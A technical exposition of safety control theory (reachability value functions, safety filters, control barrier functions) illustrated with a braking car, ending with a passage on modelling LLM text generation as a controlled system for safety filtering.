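We can compute it by starting with $V_0 = \ell$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. After $n$ rounds, the states with negative values form the tube for a horizon of $n$ steps. This is the deletion algorithm with a numerical value kept for each state. For the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, the successive values are 30, 12.5, 0, −7.5 and −10, and then stay constant. A check that looked only two seconds ahead would not have marked this state as unsafe.

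### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin proved the continuous-time counterpart. Let $V(x,t)$ be the smallest margin between time $t$ and a final time $T$. In the notation used here, it satisfies

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\Big\{0,\ \max_u \min_d\ \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = \ell(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ points in the direction of fastest increase in the value, and its dot product with the velocity $f$ is the rate at which the value changes as the system moves. The controller picks the action that makes this rate as high as possible, and the disturbance then makes it as low as possible. If the resulting rate is negative, the system is heading for a worse margin, so extending the horizon backwards lowers the value at that state. Otherwise the value stays the same.

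The "min with 0" makes the equation describe a tube. Without it, the equation would give the margin at exactly time $T$, and a controller could "avoid" failure by driving into the failure set and out the other side. To prevent that, Mitchell and colleagues gave the disturbance an extra power in their proof: it can slow the system down or freeze it. Freezing multiplies the velocity by a number between 0 and 1. A disturbance that wants a low final margin never freezes a system whose margin is getting worse, and always freezes one whose margin is getting better, which replaces every positive rate with zero. More recent papers often write the equation as a variational inequality, as Borquez, Raus and colleagues do in *DualGuard MPPI*:

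$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_d\ \nabla V \cdot f,\ \ \ell - V\Big\} = 0.$$

The second term keeps the value from ever exceeding the current margin.

The car's value function satisfies the equation. On a flat road, its rate of change is the same as the one calculated earlier for the kernel's boundary. The maximum rate is zero, at full braking, so the value no longer changes with the horizon. The equation also gives the controller, because the safest action at each state is the one that attains the maximum.

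Solutions often have kinks, where the gradient doesn't exist. For example, a boat heading for the middle of the barrier does equally well by steering left or right, and the value function has a kink there. Mathematicians therefore use a weaker notion of solution, the *viscosity solution*, which allows kinks but is still unique.

Mitchell and colleagues tested their numerical method on two aircraft that must not come within a set distance of each other. One is steered to cause a collision and the other to avoid it. Only their relative position and heading matter, so the state has three variables. This game has a known solution, and the computed boundary differed from about 240,000 points of it by under 3% of a grid cell on average and by about one cell at most. They then ran the method on roughly 1,600 examples from the air traffic control center for northern California and Nevada, where it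 detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. Mitchell's *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution* (2020) later proposed the same game as a test problem for other software.

The computed tube only approximates the exact tube given by the theorem. Mitchell and colleagues designed the numerical scheme for accuracy and warn that its errors can go in either direction, so failure may be unavoidable even from a state just outside the computed tube. Computing backward can also magnify errors when a system's nearby trajectories converge in forward time, because they spread apart in backward time. For $\dot x = -x$, an error grows about 22,000-fold over ten seconds of backward time. Mitchell (2007) points out the irony that forward simulation works best on these systems.

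### Learning the value from experience

A grid method needs a formula for $f$ and has to visit every cell. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, needs only samples of a state, the action taken and the next state. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) combines the two approaches.

The undiscounted recursion can have many solutions. For example, if the system stays forever in a state with margin 2, the true value is 2, but the recursion requires only that $V = \min\{2, V\}$, which every number up to 2 satisfies. A grid method avoids this problem by starting from $V_0 = \ell$ and working downwards. A neural network starts from arbitrary values, and if its initial value for this state is −10, no amount of training data will correct it.

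Fisac and colleagues' remedy was to mix in some of the current margin at every step:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(x),\ \max_u V\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1.$$

Now the value of the single state must satisfy $V = 2(1-\gamma) + \gamma\min\{2, V\}$, and the only solution is $V = 2$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an initial guess of −10 becomes −8.8, then −7.72, and the error shrinks by a tenth with each iteration.

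The same holds for any system. If two guesses for the value function differ by at most $e$ at every state, then after one update they differ by at most $\gamma e$, because taking the best action and taking the minimum with $\ell$ can't increase the difference, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it. A recursion with this property is a *contraction*. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach that solution from any starting point. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) identified the missing contraction as the problem with the undiscounted version. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) prove the contraction property for a fixed policy with an adversarial disturbance, and interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues for another step.

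The price is that discounting can hide a distant failure. Here are the six margins from before, assuming that the system stays at the last state and has no choices along the way:

| Step | Margin | True value | Value with $\gamma = 0.9$ | Value with $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | **+0.11** | −0.88 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.21 | −0.92 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.57 | −0.96 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.85 | −0.99 |
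| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We compute the column for 0.9 from the bottom up. At step 4, for example, the value is $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times (-1) = -0.85$. At step 1 it is $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times (-0.21)$, or about $+0.11$, which is positive even though the system is certain to fail in four steps.

How early the warning comes depends on $\gamma$. If the margin is 3 until the system suddenly fails with a margin of −1, the value $n$ steps before the failure is $3 - 4\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it turns negative only two steps ahead. With 0.99 the warning comes 28 steps ahead, and with 0.999 it comes 287 steps ahead. (A learned value for text would need a long warning, since a reply can run to thousands of tokens.)

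The discounted value is never below the true one, because the current margin is never smaller than the minimum it is mixed with. A negative discounted value is therefore reliable evidence that failure is coming, but a state with a positive value may still be unsafe. In practice, one can reduce the overestimate by raising $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, but this weakens the contraction. At $\gamma = 0.999$, each full round of updates is guaranteed to remove only 0.1% of the remaining error.

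Other researchers have looked for a better trade-off. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) multiplies each future margin by a positive factor that decays with time, which leaves the margin's sign unchanged. With a factor of 0.9 per step, the failure in the table would count as −0.66 at step 1 and remain detectable. But a failure 100 steps away would count as −0.00003, and a neural network's errors are usually far larger than that. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the minimum with a running cost, chosen so that the value is negative exactly on the tube.

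Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace numerical values with a series of classifiers trained on recorded data. The first learns which states have a safe next step, the second learns which have a next step that the first would accept, and so on. The labels are 0 or 1, so they don't fade as the horizon grows. Wang and Zhang prove that the exact version of this recursion converges to the viability kernel, under conditions much like those for the deletion algorithm. In the learned version, a state that one classifier wrongly rejects is never restored, and later classifiers may then reject the states that lead to it, so they keep any state that survives for long enough in the recorded data. They prove that the learned set stays inside the viability kernel if transitions are deterministic and classifier errors are small enough. The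 learned set may be much smaller than the kernel, because the method can't recognize an escape that doesn't appear in the data.

### Too many dimensions

Grids for the value function grow as fast as grids for the kernel. At 100 points per variable, six state variables need $10^{12}$ cells, which take up 8 terabytes at eight bytes each. In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues found computation with four or five variables slow but feasible, in line with Aubin's limit. Computers have improved since, but 100 times the memory allows only one more variable at this resolution.

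Splitting the system into parts can reduce the computation. Bansal and colleagues describe a decomposition method that computed exact tubes for quadrotor drones with six and ten state variables. If a ten-variable system separates into two parts with four variables and one with two, the number of grid cells falls from $10^{20}$ to about $2 \times 10^8$. The parts may share some variables and controls, but many systems don't separate in this way. An engineer can then remove a dependence between two parts by treating the variable from the other part as a disturbance. The resulting tube is larger than the exact one but still safe to use.

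Some methods for systems with linear equations of motion don't use a grid. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) gives algorithms that bound the backward sets from inside or outside. The computation they require grows only polynomially with the number of variables. Mitchell noted in 2007 that methods that follow trajectories had already handled systems with hundreds of variables. But most of those methods were for the easier problem of finding where a system can get to, in which every quantifier is "there exists".

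*Computing the Viability Kernel Using Maximal Reachable Sets* (Kaynama, Maidens and colleagues, 2012) shows how to compute the viability kernel by solving an easier problem, finding the states that can reach a given set. Each round of the deletion algorithm needs only the states that *can* reach a given set one step later, intersected with the constraint set. In continuous time, the system might leave the constraint set and return between two checks. To rule this out, the method first shrinks the constraint set by the greatest distance the state can travel in one interval. For a car that never exceeds 20 m/s, with a check every hundredth of a second, that distance is 20 cm.

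For linear systems they represent the sets as ellipsoids and replace each intersection with the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. The result is always an inner approximation. On a four-variable model of a Boeing 747 in cruise, it took about 10 minutes, compared with 5.4 hours for a grid with 45 points per variable. They also treated a seven-variable model of a patient under anaesthesia, for an operation lasting 30 minutes, in 986 seconds. The weakness is that every round throws away a little of the intersection. Over a long horizon the losses accumulate, and in the anaesthesia example half of the 30 attempts shrank to nothing. (The other 15 together made up the answer.)

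### Neural networks in place of the grid

For nonlinear systems with many variables, researchers now mostly approximate the value function with a neural network. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, trains a network to take a state and a time and return $V$. Training samples random states and times, measures how badly the network violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation, so nobody has to supply correct values. Memory use depends on the size of the network, which has to be large only if the tube has a complicated shape. In 2017, Bansal and colleagues could report neural approximations only for systems with two or three variables, whereas DeepReach's demonstrations had nine and ten.

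A small violation of the equation does not guarantee a small error in $V$. The equation relates values at neighbouring states and times, and the final condition requires $V$ to equal the margin function at the final time. If the network's output is slightly wrong at the final time, the error spreads to earlier times. *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes* (2024) removes this source of error by building the network so that its output equals the margin at the final time for any weights. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) instead estimates solutions by Monte Carlo sampling.

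Unlike DeepReach, which needs the equations of motion, adversarial reinforcement learning needs only a simulator. In ISAACS, a method from Fisac's group at Princeton, one network learns to control the system and another learns to disturb it, and each improves by playing against the other. A third network learns the value from their games. The same group has since trained a safety controller of this kind for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables.

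That is far beyond any grid, but it isn't comparable with the drone's ten variables, because the decomposition method computes the tube itself, to within the accuracy of the grid, while the robot's value function is only as good as the adversary it trained against. If the adversary never discovers the worst push, the learned value will be too high, and unsafe states can look safe. Rao and colleagues prove that their training method converges when the states are few enough to list in a table. With neural networks, they report "near-zero" safety violations in tests. The contraction argument doesn't guarantee zero violations there, since a network generally can't reproduce each update exactly.

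### Checking a learned value function

A learned value function can be tested after training. The simplest method is to draw random states that the network rates as safe, run the learned controller from each, and check for failures. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of these states is in fact unsafe, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ runs is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. After 13,809 runs without a failure, we can conclude that at most 0.1% of the states are unsafe, because if more were, the chance of seeing no failure would be less than one in a million. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of variables, so a system with 36 variables needs no more runs than one with two, although each simulation may take longer.

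If some runs fail, the engineer can accept only states whose learned value exceeds some positive threshold. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (2023) develops two statistical methods for choosing this threshold and stating the resulting guarantee. The methods can also allow a few failures, with a weaker guarantee, so that one rare error doesn't force the engineer to discard most of the safe set.

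Such a guarantee is weaker than the theorem about the kernel. It covers a fraction of states, drawn from whatever distribution the tester chose, and doesn't establish that any particular state is safe. It also doesn't protect against an opponent who can steer the system towards the remaining 0.1%. Each run lasts a finite time and uses a simulator with some particular disturbance. If that disturbance comes from the same adversary that the controller trained against, the test will miss the same disturbances that the training missed.

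## Safe action sets, safety filters and barrier functions

The viability kernel and the safety value function describe states, but a controller has to choose actions. At 50 m from the wall and 20 m/s, the car can still stop, but not if the driver coasts for one more second.

### Which actions are still safe

Write $K^*$ for the viability kernel, or for the worst-case kernel if there is a disturbance. The *safe action set* at a state $x$ contains the actions after which the next state is still in $K^*$, whatever the disturbance does:

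$$U_s(x) = \{u : f(x,u,d) \in K^* \text{ for every } d\}.$$

The safe action set is never empty at a state in $K^*$. From any such state, some policy avoids failure forever against every disturbance. After that policy's first action, whatever the disturbance, the rest of the policy still avoids failure from the next state, so the next state is also in $K^*$. The first action is therefore in the safe action set.

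If the state starts in $K^*$ and the controller chooses from the safe action set at every step, the system never fails, because each action keeps the state in $K^*$, which contains no failed states. The controller can use any rule to choose within the set, including choosing at random.

In the car example, with the same one-second steps as earlier and a flat road, every action is safe at 60 m and 20 m/s, including not braking. At the same speed, the driver must brake at about 2.34 m/s² or harder at 50 m, and only full braking is safe at 40 m. At 30 m the safe action set is empty.

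A check that rejects an action only if the next state is a failure can reject it too late. A driver who coasts from 60 m at 20 m/s passes this check at 60, 40 and 20 m. The car is then at the wall, still doing 20 m/s, and every action fails the check. The last chance to brake was at 40 m. A driver restricted to the safe action set would have braked fully there, and the car would have passed through 22.5, 10 and 2.5 m before stopping at the wall. Testing an action against the safe action set also means looking only one step ahead, but this is enough because the kernel already accounts for everything that happens later.

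In the graph with states A to D, the same check would allow a move from A to B, but the safe action set at A contains only the move to C.

The average of two safe actions can be unsafe. A car heading for a tree can avoid it by swerving left or right, but averaging the two steers the car straight into the tree. Borquez and colleagues used a planner that simulates many trajectories and averages their actions. The average could be unsafe even when every simulated trajectory was safe, so they also checked the average before using it.

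### The parts of a safety filter

A *safety filter* sits between the system and whatever proposes its actions, such as a student driver or a neural network in training. It passes a proposed action if it is in the safe action set and otherwise replaces it. In practice, most filters use a smaller set that is easier to compute.

*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) shows that such filters have the same three parts, even though they can look quite different. The *monitor* checks whether a proposed action is acceptable. The *fallback policy* is a known way of keeping the system safe. The *intervention rule* determines what the filter does when the monitor rejects an action. For the car, the fallback could be full braking. The monitor would then check whether the car could still stop if it followed the driver's proposed action for one second and then braked fully. If not, the intervention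 rule could apply the brakes fully, or look for the gentlest braking that passes the monitor's check.

The monitor accepts an action only if the fallback would keep the system safe starting from any state the action might lead to. Suppose the last action passed this test. If the new proposal passes too, the fallback will still work at the next step. If it fails, the filter can use the fallback now, because the last test showed that the fallback works from the current state. A filter that starts in a state where its fallback works therefore never runs out of safe actions. Control engineers call this *recursive feasibility*, meaning that if the filter's problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step. The fallback may never run, since the filter only has to preserve the option of using it.

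A filter is *least restrictive* if it changes only actions outside the safe action set. Hsu and colleagues call such a filter "perfect", because it reduces performance no more than safety requires. A policy that avoids failure against every disturbance never uses an action outside the set, since some disturbance could then take the system out of $K^*$ and force a failure. The filter therefore doesn't change any safe policy, including the best one, so one team can design the filter without knowing the task while another trains the task policy without considering safety.

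With a safety value function $V$, the least restrictive filter takes two lines:

$$\phi(x,u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \ge 0,\\[2pt] \arg\max_{u'} \min_d V\big(f(x,u',d)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The drawback is that it does nothing until the last moment and then intervenes as hard as it can. If the task policy keeps pushing towards the boundary, the system can switch rapidly between the two controllers.

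Borquez and colleagues tested a switching filter on a miniature car lapping a track at up to 1.4 m/s. The planner simulated 1,000 trajectories 50 times a second. When they only added a penalty for unsafe trajectories, the car failed at a tight corner, even when the penalty covered every state from which a collision was unavoidable. With a filter on the final action, the same planners completed laps in 16.4 to 16.5 seconds. Filtering the simulated trajectories as well brought this down to 15.1 seconds, because the planner no longer wasted samples on unsafe driving. (Better tuning might have got the unfiltered planners round the corner, but without any guarantee.)

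For most robots, finding the kernel requires too much computation. But the argument for recursive feasibility also holds for any smaller set of states outside the failure set, as long as some policy can keep the system inside it. Such sets are easy to find but often useless, like the set of states in which a robot stands still. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp because they could not find a safe way to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

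### Keeping a verified escape plan

A *predictive safety filter* needs only a small safe set, such as the parked cars, because it searches at every step for a plan that ends there. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) formulates this search as an optimization problem. Among all plans that stay in the constraint set for $N$ steps and end in the small set, the filter finds the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action. It applies that first action and plans again at the next step.

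Suppose each plan lasts five seconds and the car is 60 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s. The driver proposes to coast. The filter allows it because one second of coasting followed by four of full braking would stop the car exactly at the wall. At 40 m the driver proposes to coast again, but no valid plan now begins with coasting. The filter can still use the four seconds of braking left in the old plan, adding a second of standing still to make five. It can always extend the previous plan this way, so it is recursively feasible.

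The filter's behaviour depends on the length of its plans. The car needs four seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so a filter with four-second plans would require full braking even a kilometre from the wall. With three-second plans, it would find no plan that stops the car.

This reasoning assumes that the model is exact. To allow for prediction errors, which accumulate over a plan, Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints more for later steps. With the settings of their simulated pendulum experiment, the limits shrink by 2% one step ahead and by about 38% twenty steps ahead. In the experiment, a program learned to swing the pendulum up to 180° without passing 185°. It succeeded after eight attempts, about 30 seconds of experience, and broke the limits only when run without the filter. An error slightly larger than expected can still leave such a filter without a valid plan. *Predictive control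 barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore adds a second planning problem that always has a solution, because it penalizes violations but allows them. Solving it steers the system back to where the original problem can be solved.

A variant called *model predictive shielding* needs less computation because it does no optimization. It simulates one interval of the proposed behaviour followed by a fixed fallback, and accepts the proposal if the result is safe. With a disturbance, it has to compute the set of all states that the fallback might lead to, which is a forward reachable tube. Mitchell's objection to forward tubes does not apply because the controller has no choices to make under a fixed fallback.

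Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that a filter of this type can override a driver whose own plan was safe. If the wall were instead a level crossing 55 to 65 m ahead, with a train due in 10 seconds, a driver who planned to continue at 20 m/s would be across in just over three seconds. Model predictive shielding checks one second of driving followed by full braking, which would stop the car at 60 m, on the tracks, so it rejects the plan and brakes. Another method, *gatekeeper*, also tries switching to the fallback later. Two seconds of driving followed by braking would stop the car at 80 m, past the crossing, so gatekeeper lets the driver continue. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the driver's plan in every state where shielding does.

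Predictive filters can also use unverified components. For example, a neural network can serve as the fallback policy, with the monitor simulating it again at every step. If the simulation model is sound, a bad fallback makes the filter intervene more often but does not make the filter unsafe. This is much better than using a neural network as the monitor, which Hsu and colleagues warn provides no guarantee.

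### Control barrier functions

Instead of searching for a plan, an engineer can impose an inequality on the current action. Let $h$ be a smooth function of the state that is negative throughout the failure set, and let $C$ be the set where $h \ge 0$. Then $h$ is a *control barrier function* if at every state in $C$ some allowed action satisfies

$$\dot h(x,u) = \nabla h(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big),$$

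where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, such as $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. In words, $h$ may fall no faster than $\alpha(h)$. It can fall quickly while it is large, must slow down as it gets smaller, and cannot fall at all once it reaches zero. With $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, it never drops below $h(0)e^{-0.5t}$, which is positive at all times if $h(0)$ is.

On the boundary of $C$, where $h = 0$, the condition is Nagumo's requirement that the velocity must not point outwards. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) states the main theorem, that any Lipschitz controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in $C$ if the gradient of $h$ is never zero on the boundary. If the inequality also holds in some region around $C$, a system that noise has pushed out into that region will return, because $-\alpha(h)$ is positive there and $h$ has to rise.

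Earlier definitions required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere in $C$, which is much stricter. With the car's stopping-distance function, that condition would require full braking at any distance from the wall. The term $-\alpha(h)$ lets the system use up its spare room gradually.

The newer condition is also necessary in many cases. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves that if $C$ is compact and the system stays in it, a suitable $\alpha$ exists. This can fail for unbounded sets, and the paper gives an example with $\dot h = x_1 h + 1$. On the boundary, where $h = 0$, $h$ rises at rate 1, so the system never leaves $C$. But at any positive value of $h$, $h can fall arbitrarily fast if $x_1$ is negative enough, so no single function $\alpha$ bounds the rate of fall.

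The safe set $C$ of a valid barrier function is an inner approximation of the viability kernel. Every state in $C$ has an action that keeps the system in $C$, and $C$ contains no failed states, so $C$ is a viability domain and lies inside the kernel. When the safety value function is smooth enough, it is itself a barrier function whose safe set is the whole kernel.

In discrete time, as Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) write it in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, the condition becomes

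$$h\big(f(x,u)\big) - h(x) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big), \qquad \alpha(r) \le r.$$

The limit on $\alpha$ is new. Without it, we could choose $\alpha(r) = 2r$, and a state with $h = 10$ could jump to $h = -10$ in a single step and still satisfy the inequality. With $\alpha(r) = r$, the condition only requires the next state to be in $C$, and if $C$ is the kernel, the permitted actions are exactly those in the safe action set. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the controller react earlier. If there are finitely many actions, the filter can test each one.

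### The car's barrier and the quadratic program

The distance to the wall, $h = p$, doesn't work as a barrier for the car because its derivative, $\dot h = -v$, doesn't contain the braking $u$. Suppose $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ and the speed is 20 m/s. At 60 m the condition is $-20 \ge -30$, which holds even if the driver never brakes. At 30 m it is $-20 \ge -15$, which fails however hard the driver brakes.

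Braking changes the speed directly, and changes the distance only through the speed. The *relative degree* of a function is the number of times one must differentiate it along the motion before the action appears. Distance has relative degree two, because $\ddot p = u$. In *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, Xiao and Belta (2019) face the same problem with a car that must keep its distance from the one in front.

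Subtracting the stopping distance solves the problem. For $h = p - v^2/(2a)$, the rate of change is $\dot h = -v(1 - u/a)$, as before, so the relative degree is one. The barrier condition becomes

$$u \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha(h)}{v}\right).$$

Full braking always satisfies the barrier condition when $h \ge 0$, so $h$ is a valid barrier. At 60 m and 20 m/s with $a = 5$ m/s², we have $h = 60 - 40 = 20$ and $\alpha(h) = 10$, so the driver must brake at $5(1 - 10/20) = 2.5$ m/s² or harder.

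The table shows what each rule allows at 20 m/s. The first two rules use one-second steps, and the barrier rule uses continuous time.

| Distance | Next state must not be a failure | Safe action set | Barrier with $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | any braking or none | any braking or none | any braking or none |
| 60 m | any braking or none | any braking or none | at least 2.5 m/s² |
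| 50 m | any braking or none | at least 2.34 m/s² | at least 3.75 m/s² |
| 40 m | any braking or none | only 5 m/s² | only 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | any braking or none | nothing | nothing |

The barrier has the same safe set as the kernel, but it begins to brake earlier. This makes the ride smoother than with the switching filter, but the barrier also overrides some actions that were still safe.

To turn the inequality into a filter, choose the permitted action closest to the proposed one, $u_{\text{prop}}$. In most applications the action enters the law of motion linearly, so that $\dot h = A(x) + B(x)u$. Here $A$ is the rate at which $h$ changes if the controller does nothing, and $B$ is the effect of the action on that rate. The filter then solves

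$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A + Bu \ge -\alpha(h).$$

This is a *quadratic program*, an optimization problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. With one constraint and no limits on the action, the solution is a formula, which Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, use for a model of a transformer:

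$$u^* = u_{\text{prop}} + \max\left\{0,\ \frac{-\alpha(h) - A - Bu_{\text{prop}}}{\|B\|^2}\right\} B^\top.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal violates the condition. If there is no violation, the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. Otherwise, it moves the proposal in the direction that raises $\dot h$ most efficiently, just far enough to satisfy the condition. At 60 m and 20 m/s, $A = -20$ and $B = 20/5 = 4$. If the driver proposes to coast, the violation is $-10 + 20 = 10$ and the correction is $(10/16) \times 4 = 2.5$ m/s². If the driver proposes 3 m/s², the violation is negative, so the filter makes no correction.

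Limits on the action add linear constraints, so the problem remains a quadratic program, though it usually needs a numerical solver. Such solvers are fast enough for robots. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* reports that controllers of this general type have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on scale cars and a human-sized walking robot.

The continuous theory doesn't account for computers holding each action constant until the next update. If the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² for a full second, $h$ falls from 20 to 10.6. That is below the continuous condition's bound of 12.1, but still well above zero. With the same $\alpha$, the discrete condition only requires $h$ to stay above 10, and braking at 2.34 m/s² is enough.

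A disturbance raises the requirement. On the road whose slope may cancel 1 m/s² of braking, $h = p - v^2/8$ is only 10 at 60 m. The condition must hold for the steepest slope:

$$-20 + \frac{20(u - 1)}{4} \ge -5,$$

which gives $u \ge 4$ m/s² instead of 2.5.

The barrier also lets the car come to rest touching the wall. An engineer who wants some clearance can subtract it from $h$. Singh and colleagues instead use a penalty that grows without limit as $h$ approaches a chosen clearance, which keeps $h$ from reaching it. They add a controller that restores a larger clearance after any approach.

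### Second-order barriers and limits on the action

Often nobody has a formula like the stopping distance, and the engineer has to start from a function of relative degree two. Xiao and Belta handle this by stacking two conditions. Define

$$\psi(x) = \dot h + k_1 h, \qquad \text{and require} \qquad \dot\psi \ge -k_2\psi,$$

with positive constants $k_1$ and $k_2$. The requirement keeps $\psi$ non-negative if it starts that way. But $\psi \ge 0$ means $\dot h \ge -k_1 h$, which is the ordinary barrier condition for $h$, so $h$ stays non-negative too. The argument needs both functions to be non-negative at the start. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) likewise stresses that the guarantee covers only the intersection of the two sets, which is smaller than the set where $h \ge 0$. (The constants can be replaced by more general increasing functions, and a higher relative degree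 needs a longer stack.)

For the car with $h = p$, the function is $\psi = k_1 p - v$, and the requirement becomes

$$u \ge (k_1 + k_2)v - k_1 k_2\, p.$$

Braking now appears in the condition, but the condition can require more braking than the car has. With $k_1 = k_2 = 0.5$, a car at 50 m and 20 m/s has $\psi = 5$, so it is inside the supposedly safe set. The formula requires it to brake at 7.5 m/s², which it can't do. The stacked barrier therefore fails in a state from which the car could still stop with 10 m to spare.

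Smaller constants avoid the conflict. On the boundary $\psi = 0$, the required braking is $k_1 v$, so for speeds up to 20 m/s and brakes of 5 m/s² we need $k_1 \le 0.25$. With $k_1 = k_2 = 0.25$ the barrier is valid, but a car at 20 m/s is in its safe set only if it is at least 80 m away, twice the true stopping distance. Xiao and Belta take a similar approach for general systems, scaling down the functions in the stack until the requirements fit within the control limits.

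Many robots have constraints of this type. In a simulation that Ames and colleagues describe, a two-legged robot walks over stepping stones by keeping its swinging foot inside one circle and outside another. Both constraints limit the foot's position, but the motors produce forces, so both have relative degree two.

Another way to respect the limits is to build the barrier function from a fallback policy that the system can carry out. Let $h(x)$ be the smallest margin that occurs when the system follows this policy from $x$. For the car, full braking gives the stopping-distance barrier again, and a gentler fallback gives a more cautious one. Ames and colleagues state smoothness conditions under which $h$ is a barrier function that always permits the fallback policy's action. The safety value function uses the best policy instead of a fixed one, so it is never smaller than $h$. However, a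 filter needs the gradient of $h$ as well as its value, and estimating gradients by simulation takes a lot of computation when the state has many variables.

### Separating safe from unsafe is not enough

Any margin function separates the failure set from all other states. For a margin function $h$ to be a barrier function, every state where $h \ge 0$ must also have an action within the system's limits that satisfies the inequality. Without that property, the set where $h \ge 0$ may contain states from which failure is unavoidable. From those states, the filter will eventually have no action to choose.

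A function can have the right relative degree and still fail as a barrier function. The function $p - v^2/20$ is negative for every car inside the wall, and braking affects its first derivative, but it assumes brakes of 10 m/s². At 20 m from the wall and 20 m/s, its value is zero and the condition requires twice the braking our car has. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives a subtler example, a candidate second-order barrier that fails for every choice of the increasing functions. The action's effect on the second derivative is proportional to one of the state variables, so it vanishes whenever that variable is zero.

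The same applies to a classifier that has learned to tell safe states from unsafe ones. If it correctly labels every state as failed or not failed, then for the car it has learned the sign of $p$, and a filter that used it would let the car drive past its last braking point. Training it on the boundary of the kernel instead would help, but someone would still have to check that some allowed action satisfies the inequality at every state in the set, not just at those in the training data.

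## Text generation as a controlled system

To apply any of these methods to text, someone has to decide what counts as the state, what counts as an action and how much happens in one step. For the car these choices were obvious. For text, researchers have made them in several ways:

| State | One step | Action | Does the state settle the odds of what follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole prefix | One token | The next token | Yes |
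| The last $C$ tokens | One token | The next token | Yes, if the model reads nothing older |
| The key-value cache and the latest logits | One token | The next token | Yes |
| The last token's hidden state | One token | A vector added to it | In theory, but not reliably in practice |
| All tokens' vectors at one layer | One layer | The weights, or an added vector | Yes, up to the last layer |
| The whole conversation | One turn | A reply or a prompt | Only with a model of the user |
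| The world, the agent and the user | One physical act | A command of many tokens | Yes, but nobody can observe all of it |

The last column matters because membership in the kernel and the safety value function depend only on the state. If two situations share a state but have different futures, the same result cannot be right for both.

### Testing each state

The prefix passes the test, because with fixed weights and decoding settings it determines the probability of every next token.

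At every layer, attention uses two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value. Programs that run language models store these vectors in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them at every step. In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) first describe the generation loop as a system whose state is this cache and the latest logits. This description is exact, since the cache is computed from the prefix and contains everything later steps need from it. But the state grows with every token, by 262,144 numbers in a model with 32 layers whose keys and values have 4,096 numbers each.

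*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the state from growing by using only the last $C$ tokens, so each new token pushes out the oldest one. There are finitely many states, though far too many to list. The window is enough to generate the next token, but not to tell whether the output has already failed. If a banned word makes the output fail, that word can later drop out of the window, so the state needs an extra bit to record that it occurred. If the harm comes from two passages that are dangerous only in combination, one bit is not enough.

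If layer depth is treated as time, the state after each layer must include every token's vector, because attention in the next layer mixes them. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues treat the weights as the control input. Training is then an open-loop control problem, in which the trainer fixes every layer's weights in advance. After training, no control input remains unless someone adds a vector between layers. The run ends at the last layer, so a requirement to stay in a safe set "for ever" covers at most about a hundred steps.

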